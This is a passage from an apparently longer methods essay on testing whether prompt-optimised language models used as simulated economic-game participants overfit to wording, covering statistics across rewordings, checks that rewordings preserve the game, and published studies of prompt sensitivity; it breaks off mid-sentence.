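A formulation preserves information if, for every goal, the best possible agent reading it earns as much reward as the best possible agent given the original observations and goal. Two formulations can both meet this condition and still differ in how easily the agent under test reads them, because the condition concerns only the best possible agent. Suppose an untuned agent succeeds in 40% of attempts on fᵢ and 20% on fⱼ, and training on fᵢ raises these rates to 90% and 70%. The 20-point gap counts as prompt overfitting, even though it existed before training and the agent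 improved by 50 points on both formulations. Replacing J with the gain over the untuned agent would give a stricter definition that excludes this case.

The word "some" means that one bad formulation is enough to show overfitting, however well the agent does on the rest. A researcher who tries more formulations is therefore more likely to find overfitting, and a clean result applies only to the formulations tested.

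### Wordings as a random sample

If the mixture keeps its gain on three rewordings, the tester hopes it will also do so on others that nobody has written yet. Running the model many more times on the same three doesn't help much in finding out whether it will.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with words, and Herbert H. Clark named it in a 1973 paper, "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One experimenter wants to show that people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs, and another wants to show the opposite. There is actually no difference. Each picks a fixed list of nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on it. Both can get a statistically significant result, because one list happens to contain easy nouns and the other easy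 verbs. Each result is correct for the words on its list but doesn't support a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

It is a mistake to treat an experiment's words as fixed, as if any other list would have given the same result, when they are a random sample from a larger population. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that two common tests could exceed their intended false-positive rate by a factor of at least 10 in extreme cases, which would raise a 5% rate to at least 50%. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni extends the argument from words to stimuli, tasks and research sites, arguing that psychologists routinely treat their participants as a random sample but seldom do the same for the other things they want to generalise over.

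Ball and colleagues applied the argument to prompts by asking GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appears in a list. With 20 items, it was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. Each figure comes from 500 lists, so the usual 95% margin of error around the lower one is about 4.4 percentage points. That margin covers only variation from the choice of lists. Changing the wording moved the result by 28 points, and they conclude that the margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

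A simple model shows how much the number of wordings matters. Suppose that a researcher tests W wordings with n runs each. The true scores of the wordings vary with standard deviation σ_w, and single runs of one wording vary around its true score with standard deviation σ. The mean over n runs of one wording then has variance σ_w² + σ²/n. Averaging over W independent wordings divides this by W, so the variance of the overall mean is

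σ_w²/W + σ²/(Wn).

More runs reduce only the second term. With σ_w = 0.3, σ = 1 and 3,000 runs in all, that term is 1/3,000 however the researcher divides the runs:

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.03 |

A researcher who ignored the differences between wordings would report a standard error of 0.02 in every row. Doubling the number of runs on three wordings would leave the true standard error at 0.17. Manning and Horton's margin of error for their population of games has the same structure, with games in place of wordings. They point out that once each game has a few human players, precision depends mainly on the number of games.

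A rewording test measures the gain, so σ_w should be the spread of the gain across wordings. This is often smaller than the spread of the distances, because a confusing description tends to hurt both the baseline and the optimised result. Suppose the distances for the baseline and the optimised result each have a spread of 0.3 across wordings, and their correlation is 0.8. If both run on the same wordings, the gain has a spread of 0.19. If they run on separate sets, the difference between a distance from one set and a distance from the other has a spread of 0.42. This is another reason to run the baseline on every wording.

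Researchers usually do this analysis with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates both an average effect and how much it varies across items. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a version for language models that treats both sessions and items as random. It adds that when the same items appear in both conditions, the regression may also need to let the condition's effect vary by item. In a rewording test, the items are the wordings, the conditions are the baseline and the optimised result, and the variation in the effect is how much the gain varies between wordings.

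The formula assumes the wordings are random draws from some population. Five rewordings by one person are not random draws, and they probably resemble one another more than descriptions written by different researchers would. The standard error from such a set will therefore tend to be too small.

### Repeated runs, the worst wording and the threshold

Scores also vary when the same model runs on the same prompt again. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 100 times on each of ten prompts that asked for uses of a plastic bottle. These differences between runs accounted for 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 34% of the variance in how many there were. One run per prompt would not have been enough to distinguish this variation from an effect of the prompt.

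The control is to run the original wording again and treat the new answers as if they came from a rewording. The retained gain should be 100%, apart from chance variation. If several repeats range from 92% to 108%, a retained gain of 95% on a real rewording is no evidence of a loss.

*JudgeSense* (2026) builds this control into its measure of how consistently language models grade answers. It treats the agreement between repeated runs of one wording as a ceiling and attributes only the shortfall below that ceiling to paraphrasing. Rewording produced a shortfall on all four tasks. The shortfall shrank towards zero for models whose repeated runs often disagreed, so random variation can hide sensitivity to wording as well as be mistaken for it.

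The number of repeats worth running depends on the temperature. In Chen, Qian and colleagues' *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models chose which software tools to call, at a temperature of 0. Results changed between identical runs for at most 2.7% of the test items, and the typical spread across rewordings was 11 to 58 times the spread across reruns. Under such conditions, almost every run should use a new wording. Simulated participants need more repeats, because their answers have to vary to match a human distribution. Manning and Horton used a temperature of 1.

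An average over wordings can also hide a complete failure. If the gain stays at 2.4 on nine rewordings and drops to zero on the tenth, the mean retained gain is still 90%, but someone who used the tenth wording would get no benefit from the optimisation. The result on the worst wording should therefore be reported beside the mean. However, this result usually gets lower as more wordings are tested. If gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest of three will on average be 0.25 below the mean, and the lowest of thirty 0.61 below it. The worst wording's low result is also partly due to chance, and running that wording again will show how much.

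The researcher should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) did this in *AlienBench* for a benchmark that asks ten models to describe an alien creature and scores how far it departs from Earth animals, from 0 to 10. They wrote five rewordings of the basic request. They counted two wordings as stable if the models' rankings correlated at 0.9 or more and their scores differed by at most 1.0 point on average. Only one of the 15 pairs met both conditions, and they advise against comparing scores from different wordings.

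Without a fixed threshold, the same data could have supported a more reassuring conclusion, because the rankings agreed more closely than chance would predict in 23 of 30 comparisons and the median correlation was 0.75.

But the threshold was probably too strict for the amount of data. Each model gave only ten responses to each rewording, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that sampling noise may explain some of the failures. The spread of scores they report for the original request implies that two batches of ten responses to identical wording would correlate at only about 0.84. Many pairs would have fallen below the threshold even if wording had no effect. Repeated runs of the original request would have revealed this and suggested either a lower threshold or more responses.

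The threshold also determines how many rewordings a test needs. Suppose the original gain is 2.4, the gain varies by 0.3 across wordings, and the other figures are as in the table of standard errors. With three rewordings, the 95% confidence interval for the retained gain extends about 31 percentage points either side of the estimate, partly because it is hard to estimate the spread from only three wordings. With thirty, it extends about 5 points. A requirement that the mixture keep at least 75% of its gain would be nearly impossible to check with three rewordings, but fairly easy with thirty.

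If a test covers several experiments or models, the researcher should also name the comparisons that will decide the outcome. *JudgeSense* has four, one for each task. It corrects their significance levels for the number of tests and treats the results for individual models as exploratory. A researcher who adjusts the optimised result after a failed test has to write new rewordings for the next test, because the old rewordings have become part of the optimisation.

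## Writing rewordings that leave the experiment unchanged

A fall in the gain is evidence of overfitting to wording only if the rewording describes the same experiment. The choices, payoffs and information have to stay the same, and so does the response format, meaning the way the model gives its answer. For two-player games, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a precise condition for the choices and payoffs. Let uᵢ(a₁, a₂) be player i's payoff when the players choose actions a₁ and a₂. In a payoff-equivalent description, each original action a corresponds to exactly one new action a′, and

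uᵢ′(a₁′, a₂′) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

for both players and every pair of actions.

A description can meet this condition and still be a poor rewording. If someone replaced the ten requests in the 11–20 game with ten random letters and listed all the payoffs in a table, the payoffs would match, but 20 would no longer stand out. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, call 20 the natural anchor for level-k reasoning because it is the highest and most visible number. If the level-k mixture lost its gain on the lettered version, the missing anchor would explain the loss just as well as overfitting would.

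### From layout to cover story

The table starts from a shortened version of the 11–20 instructions and moves from the smallest kind of change to the largest. The last row is a faulty rewrite.

| Change | Instructions |
|---|---|
| None | Each player requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. |
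| Layout | (a) Each player requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. (b) A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. |
| Synonyms | Each participant asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and gets that sum. A participant who asks for precisely one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. |
| Syntax | What each player receives is the amount that player requests, a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. If a player's request is exactly one shekel less than the other's, that player receives 20 more. |
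| Order | A bonus of 20 shekels goes to a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other. Each player also receives the amount requested, a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. |
| Names | You and Noam each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. If one of you requests exactly one shekel less than the other, that person receives 20 more. |
| Cover story | Two gardeners each bill a client for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and the client pays both bills. A gardener whose bill is exactly one shekel lower than the other's receives 20 more. |
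| Faulty | Each player requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests less than the other receives 20 more. |

Changing the layout or option labels can easily alter the response format. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, replaced open questions with multiple-choice ones, and the answers of all four models they tested changed significantly in about half of the games. In a separate task, where the model divides 100 points between two accounts, their multiple-choice version also removed choices, since it offered only 21 divisions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) varies the letters that stand for actions in repeated games. This leaves the experiment unchanged only if the payoff table and the record of earlier rounds use the new letters too.

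A synonym can change the experiment if it implies a different rule. Replacing "requests" with "bids", for example, would suggest an auction, in which the winner pays. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to the words and syntax of three sets of test questions. For the word changes, they told Llama-3.3-70B to substitute suitable synonyms while keeping the meaning and any specialist terms. The model had to list its substitutions alongside the new text, which makes each one easy to check. In reading-comprehension passages, it also had to leave the answer phrase unchanged.

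Their own worked example shows how easily rewording can lose a specialist term. The correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The reworded question changes this to "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of any theory. Someone who knew the theory by name might not recognise the new phrase, so a wrong answer to the reworded question need not reflect a dependence on wording.

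To vary the syntax, Kostić and colleagues used a parser to find the subject, object and other parts of each main clause. Fixed rules then determined which of eight transformations could apply, such as making an active sentence passive or changing "gives the player 20 shekels" to "gives 20 shekels to the player". The software picked one of the applicable transformations at random, and Llama carried it out without altering subordinate clauses.

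Rewording rules that suit test questions can still change the meaning of a game's instructions. The original 11–20 instructions include the sentence "Each player will receive the amount he requests." It meets all the conditions for conversion to the passive, because it has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it" and the verb is not "have". But the passive version, "The amount he requests will be received by each player", suggests that both players receive the amount one person requests. Llama also had instructions to preserve the content of each sentence, so it might have avoided this change, but the rules alone would not have prevented it.

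Changing the order of information can separate a word from what it refers to. If the bonus comes first, as in the table, "20 more" no longer makes sense because the reader doesn't yet know what the 20 is added to. In games where players take turns, the new order also has to make clear who moves first and what the second player knows when their turn comes.

Names can carry information about stakes and roles. Changing shekels to dollars would raise the stakes several times over. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) replaces the role labels in a four-player game about pollution with near-synonyms, but keeps the role descriptions and payoffs. "Manufacturer" would probably be a fair substitute for one of the roles, the Industrialist, but "polluter" would add a judgement about what this player does.

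A new cover story changes most of the words at once, so it is the strongest test and the easiest to get wrong. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retells a public-goods game as a community project. In the new version, players choose between an "Accountable" group, which can punish its members, and an "Independent" group, which cannot. The mechanics are identical to the original game's, but "Accountable" sounds like praise. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) presents one investigation task in several settings, including a corporate IT department and a mansion mystery. Every setting has four stages, six locations and four types of action, but the number of characters ranges from five to seven and the number of documents from 12 to 15. The extra documents play the same role in the task, but they give the model more to read.

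A story can even add a goal without stating it outright. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 played a prisoner's dilemma framed either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends aiming for compromise. From the published charts, they estimated that GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version and cooperated 99% of the time in the friends version. The payoffs were the same, but "aiming for compromise" comes close to an instruction to cooperate.

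### Checking that the game is the same

Solving the reworded game exposes the faulty rewrite in the table. Without the words "exactly one shekel", undercutting by any amount wins the bonus. As in the original game, every request that players use in equilibrium must earn 20 on average. A request for x earns x + 20 × P(the other requests more than x), which equals 20 only if

P(the other requests more than x) = (20 − x)/20.

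This gives a probability of 5% for each number from 12 to 20 and 55% for 11. In the original game's equilibrium, players never choose a number below 15.

Level-k theory would not have revealed the mistake, because the best reply in the faulty rewrite is still to undercut the expected request by one. A matching equilibrium doesn't prove equivalence either, because the cycle version has the same equilibrium as the original but people play it differently. Comparing the full payoff tables is safer. Each player has 100 possible payoffs, one for every pair of requests. The faulty rewrite changes 36 of them, and the cycle version changes one.

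Software can do some of this work. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024) uses GPT-4o to translate described games into formal logic, mostly with high accuracy. When a description gave no numerical payoffs, the model could usually infer suitable ones. In an equivalence check, filling such gaps could hide a payoff that the rewording left out. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a simpler check that rejects any rewritten maths problem whose numbers differ from the original's. The faulty 11–20 rewrite would probably pass this check, because it keeps every number written in digits.

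Comprehension questions test the rules directly: "If you request 17 and the other player requests 19, how much do you receive?" The answer is 17 in the original game and 37 in the faulty one. Requests of 18 and 19 would give the same answer in both games. The tester should ask the model these questions in a separate session, so that they don't become part of the experiment description. A wrong answer may mean that the rewording is faulty or that the model can't follow it, so people should answer the questions too. Almost none of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave the model such questions.

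Independent readers can catch changes that don't alter the payoff table, such as a hint about what the other player will do, but what they catch depends heavily on their instructions. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), readers accept a paraphrase only if it adds, removes or changes no key entity, relation or condition. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three readers judged whether pairs of prompts set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 for the same prompts, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two prompts set the same task.

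Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, also used software to check whether each version of a question follows from the other. Both directions matter because a faulty rewording can pass the check in one of them. If any undercut wins the bonus, then undercutting by exactly one does too, so the original bonus rule follows from the faulty one but not the reverse. When people checked about 1,250 of the accepted pairs, agreement was 92–98%, depending on the dataset. But if 5% of accepted rewordings are faulty, a set of thirty has a 79% chance of containing at least one.

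In back-translation, one person translates a text and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Differences between the original and the back-translation show where the meaning may have changed. This check might have helped Han and colleagues. Their Arabic and Chinese prompts described the players' objective differently from the other prompts, so they could not attribute differences between languages to language alone. For a rewording within one language, a reader who has seen only the new version can write out the rules from it, for comparison with the original rules.

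The model that writes the rewordings should not be the one under test, because it may favour phrasing that it handles well. A model that judges its own rewordings may also repeat its misreadings. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge the paraphrases, and it was also one of the 13 models they tested. Llama-3.3-70B had a similar double role in the study by Kostić and colleagues. It lost 9.3 points of accuracy on the reworded general-knowledge questions, compared with an average loss of 7.7, so there is no sign that it benefited.

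### When people react to the wording too

A rewording can pass all these checks and still change what people do. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that was called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. The name affected cooperation far more than the players' acquaintances had predicted, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

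The main difficulty with rewording tests of simulated participants is that rewording can change how real people behave. Suppose 60% of people cooperate under a game's original name and 35% under a new one. A model that reproduced both figures exactly would have a KL divergence of 0.13 from the original human data when it played the renamed game. A model that ignored the name and still cooperated 60% of the time would have a divergence of zero, so it would score better despite being the worse model of people.

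People's reasoning also depends on content. In the Wason selection task, they see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. They have to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. The correct choices are D and 7, but many people pick 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards to check are then "beer" and "16". Psychologists call this a *content effect*. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that realistic rules helped both people and language models, though for two of the five models the advantage was only marginally significant. A model tuned to reproduce people's mistakes with letters and numbers should therefore make fewer mistakes on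 the bar version.

A clearer explanation can change behaviour. Freeman, Kimbrough and colleagues (2018), in *Instructions*, gave people a decision in which one choice clearly paid the most, and many chose something else. Improving the content of the instructions reduced these lower-paying choices by about half. If a tester clarifies a confusing description, the human data collected with the original wording may therefore no longer apply.

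The most direct remedy is to collect human data on the new wording, as Lampinen and colleagues did for their new reasoning problems. The tester then measures the gain on the rewording against these new choices instead of the original ones. Participants should come from one pool and receive the original or the new wording at random. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Each wording can have few participants, because with KL divergence the gain is an average over individual human choices and doesn't require a full distribution for every wording. Manning and Horton used about three people per game, and a tester could spread 300 people over thirty wordings.

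It is easier to use a rewording that earlier experiments have found not to change people's behaviour. Engel and Rand (2014) found no difference in prisoner's dilemma play between neutral and cooperative descriptions, although people cooperated less under a competitive one. They suggest that people assume a cooperative setting by default. *Neutral versus loaded instructions in a bribery experiment* (Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) found no significant difference in behaviour between a game openly described as bribery and an abstract version. But with only 18 independent observations per version, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. A tester needs evidence that any effect is small, and a non-significant result is not enough to show that.

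Economists have traditionally kept instructions abstract so that context doesn't influence participants' choices. But Alekseev, Charness and Gneezy (2017), in *Experimental methods*, point out that a meaningful context, such as "employer and worker" instead of "player 1 and player 2", can help participants understand the task. A tester can't assume that people would play the abstract and contextual versions the same way.

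If there is no suitable human evidence, the tester can keep to small changes, such as layout and synonyms, which seem less likely to affect people. This makes the test weaker, because much of the original wording remains. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, avoided the problem by giving their models the exact instructions from the human study. This keeps the human data comparable but provides no evidence about other wordings.

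This difficulty doesn't arise if the score depends only on payoffs. An agent meant to earn as much as possible has no reason to act differently when only the wording changes. Such a test suits trained agents and problems with a correct solution, but it can't show whether a model has learned how people decide.

### The same knapsack in everyday clothes

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, used problems of this kind to test whether a new cover story makes a task harder for a model. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit, and the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. All three are NP-hard, which means no known method solves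 every large instance quickly.

The researchers generated 150 random instances of each problem, with 4 to 9 points or cities, or 4 to 24 items. They described every instance in textbook terms and in three everyday settings, which they call costumes. In the knapsack costumes, a lemonade seller chooses between customers' offers, a tourist chooses sights in Paris and a host chooses party decorations. The numbers mostly stay the same, although 1 kg becomes 10 minutes in the Paris version.

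They also inverted the rules. In inverted graph colouring, *unconnected* points must have different colours, and to compensate, every connected pair becomes unconnected and vice versa. The inverted knapsack problem asks for the least valuable items that reach a minimum weight, and the best answer is exactly the set of items that the original solution left behind. The inverted travelling salesman problem asks for the longest trip, with distances altered so that the best route stays the same. The inverted problems are therefore as hard as the originals, but they are structural variants because their rules and data have changed.

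The table compares two of the several ways the researchers prompted GPT-4o. In one, the model reasoned in words after seeing a worked example. In the other, it wrote a program that passed the problem to an exact solver. The figures are the percentage of instances for which it found the best solution, averaged across the three costumes.

| Problem | Method | Textbook | Costumes | Inverted textbook |
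|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | reasoning | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| Graph colouring | program | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| Knapsack | reasoning | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Knapsack | program | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| Travelling salesman | reasoning | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Travelling salesman | program | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |

The costumes lowered accuracy most when GPT-4o wrote programs for graph colouring and the travelling salesman. They hardly affected accuracy on the knapsack problem. Because the solver did the searching, the difficulty must have come from turning the story into a correct program. When the model solved graph colouring by reasoning instead, inverting the rules left almost no correct answers, even though the same colourings were allowed. Only about 10% of its failed answers to inverted problems, across all three types, would have been right under the textbook rules, so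 it was not simply overlooking the inversion.

A new cover story did not always make problems harder. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote programs for graph colouring, the cover story raised its success rate from 14.0% to 34.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost 12 points on the travelling salesman problem when it reasoned in words, but only about 3 on graph colouring.

Duchnowski and colleagues argue that description length can't explain the gaps, but their word counts leave some doubt. The shortest travelling-salesman problems take 124 words in textbook form and 227 to 251 in costume. The knapsack descriptions differ much less in length and show the smallest gaps. Each problem has only three costumes, so the 150 instances give little evidence of how results would vary across other stories.

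The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would also find the tasks harder with cover stories. A familiar setting helps people in the Wason task, but here it more often made the models do worse. In a rewording test, a cover story can therefore make a task harder or easier even for the untuned baseline.

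## How much language models vary with wording before any optimisation

Nobody had tuned the models in the knapsack study on the textbook versions, so a fall in performance after rewording may be unrelated to optimisation. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. A tester needs to know roughly how large it usually is to judge whether a fall is unusual.

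The early studies are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the numbering of options, and accuracy still varied considerably. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which models scored best, and called for tests that use many prompts instead of one. Later researchers have run similar tests with a wider range of changes.

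### From typos to paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, one of the broadest recent studies, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests, six of them multiple-choice, and ran them on two commercial models and six open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Some changes damaged words through typos, deletions or misplaced spaces. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, or added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o also paraphrased the questions. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of those checked still contained all the crucial information.

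The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that each model lost on the worst version of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
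| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

For a rewording test, the last column matters most, since a careful rewording contains no typos or stray quotation marks. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points even on the worst paraphrase. The exception was GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. But Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them into standard language that models handle well, so rewordings by people could lower scores more.

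An average score can also stay the same while individual answers change. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues set Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, for every question in every version. They then split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions in their average Y + average variance of Y within a question.

The first part is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if a model often gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Suppose a model always gets 60 out of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right in half of the versions. Its average score is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second part is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total. The score could still be exactly 70% in every version if gains on some questions offset losses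 on others.

The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are upper limits, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of a change from variation between identical runs. The shares also include the effects of typos and padding, so paraphrases alone would presumably account for less.

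Reasoning step by step reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three kinds of word damage only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points, but it more than halved the effect of presentation in Dong and colleagues' games. Reasoning may help a model ignore a player's name more than it helps with a misspelt question.

### Synonyms in exam questions

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models and found that synonyms lowered scores more than new sentence structures did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms reduced accuracy by 7.7 points on average and new sentence structures by 1.6. The gap was smaller on the other two tests. In reading comprehension, scored by how many words the answer shared with the correct one, the losses were 3.4 and 2.7 points. On a test of clinical advice with a maximum score of 50, they were 1.3 and 0.5.

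The MMLU loss is much larger than the losses from paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, which also includes MMLU. This is probably because Kostić and colleagues' software replaced words in the answer options too, sometimes including technical terms like Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs". If the software had spoiled a fixed set of questions, every competent model would lose about the same amount. Consistent with this, the fifteen models that scored at least 66% on the original questions all lost between 7.8 and 10.2 points, although they ranged from 4 billion to well over 200 billion parameters. So part of the 7.7-point loss probably reflects faulty rewordings rather than sensitivity to wording.

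### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each test, and compared two ways of scoring.

The conventional way to score a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, and take the most probable one as its choice. This can go wrong if a template leads the model to begin with other words, such as "The answer is", because the probability of a letter at that point may have little to do with the answer the model would go on to give. The alternative is to let the model reply freely and have a second model judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

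On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when a judge scored the answers. The judge also made the rankings of the four open-weight models much more consistent, raising their average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional software could already recognise equivalent expressions, results were stable with either method, which suggests that rigid matching caused the variation on the other tasks.

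The reading-comprehension results from Kostić and colleagues, who scored the same answers by three rules, support the same conclusion. Synonyms lowered the average score of their 23 models by 4.2 points when answers had to match exactly, 3.4 when they earned credit for shared words and 1.8 when they earned credit for similar meaning. The three scales are not strictly comparable, but rigid scoring seems to have exaggerated the loss, though it did not cause all of it.

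Hua and colleagues' argument applies to tests where software might fail to recognise a correct answer. It may explain part of the losses in *Brittlebench*, where the models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. It can't easily explain the losses on the clinical test, where a language model already judges free-text answers against a list of criteria. It also doesn't apply to behaviour that software can record directly, such as how much reasoning a model writes or which files it opens.

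Hua and colleagues' own data also show considerable variation in individual answers. For each test, human annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Whether the model was right depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of this.

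A benchmark score can stay stable even when individual answers change, because it averages over many questions. Suppose a new template raises or lowers a model's chance of success on each question by about 30 percentage points, independently of the others. Over 1,000 questions, the average would typically move by only 30/√1,000, or about 0.9 points. Simulated experiments usually lack this averaging across questions. In the 11–20 game, the model answers the same question 1,000 times, so any shift caused by rewording that question does not average out. The stability of individual answers is therefore a better guide for a rewording test than the stability of benchmark scores.

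Rigid scoring can also distort a rewording test. If a reworded game leads a model to reply "one below the maximum" instead of a number, the software may discard the reply, and the remaining replies may not be typical. Scoring a model by the probability it gives to a participant's keypress, as in the study by Binz and colleagues, has a similar weakness to the multiple-choice tests. After a rewording, some probability may go to a space or a quotation mark instead of either key. For each wording, the tester should therefore report how many replies the software could not read, or how much probability fell outside the permitted responses.

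### Short and detailed instructions

The studies so far are mostly about exam questions. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had four models classify messages that people wrote during economics experiments. In two of the three tasks, the model judged a player's level of strategic reasoning from a message, using the same level-k theory as in the 11–20 game. In the third, it decided whether a message contained a promise. The correct label was the one that two human coders had agreed on.

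The study used two kinds of prompt. The short one described the categories in one line, while the detailed one reproduced the instructions given to the human coders, including the rules of the experiment and, for the two strategic tasks, the theory. The study also varied the layout and framing of each. A change of framing might remove the sentence telling the model it was a behavioural economist.

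| | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Layout changes with a significant effect | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Framing changes with a significant effect | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

Half of the twelve layout effects occurred in one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The effects had no consistent direction, so a layout that helped on one task could hurt on another. Çelebi and Penczynski also reworded the detailed instructions by translating them into Turkish or German and back. When the prompt had no worked examples, this rewording changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

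The amount of detail in the instructions mattered far more. When GPT 5.4 judged strategic reasoning in a voting game, its accuracy was 47% with the short instructions and 81% with the detailed ones. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording probably results from vague prompts or small models. They used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.001), so they could have missed effects of a few points. Three of the four remaining framing effects also occurred with GPT 5.4. In all three, a sentence naming the type of game raised accuracy by about three points, even though the prompt already contained the rules.

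The implications for simulated participants are less clear. Detailed coding instructions come close to determining the correct label. A complete description of the 11–20 game explains the payoffs but leaves the player free to request any of ten amounts. Even a long description therefore resembles the short coding instructions, and the model may follow whatever the wording suggests. The level-k prompts add some of the missing guidance, so a mixture of them might vary less with wording than the baseline does. A rewording could then change the gain mainly by moving the baseline. This is only an inference from a different kind of task, but the tester can easily check it by reporting both distances.

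### Why prompts with the same meaning move apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an explanation inside the models. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which the later layers use to calculate the probability of the next word. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the next word is the correct answer y. If the two states are close together, then

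log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

Here g is the gradient, which gives the effect on the log probability of a small change in each number in h₀. The size of g · (h₁ − h₀) can't exceed the length of g times the length of h₁ − h₀, so, to the same approximation,

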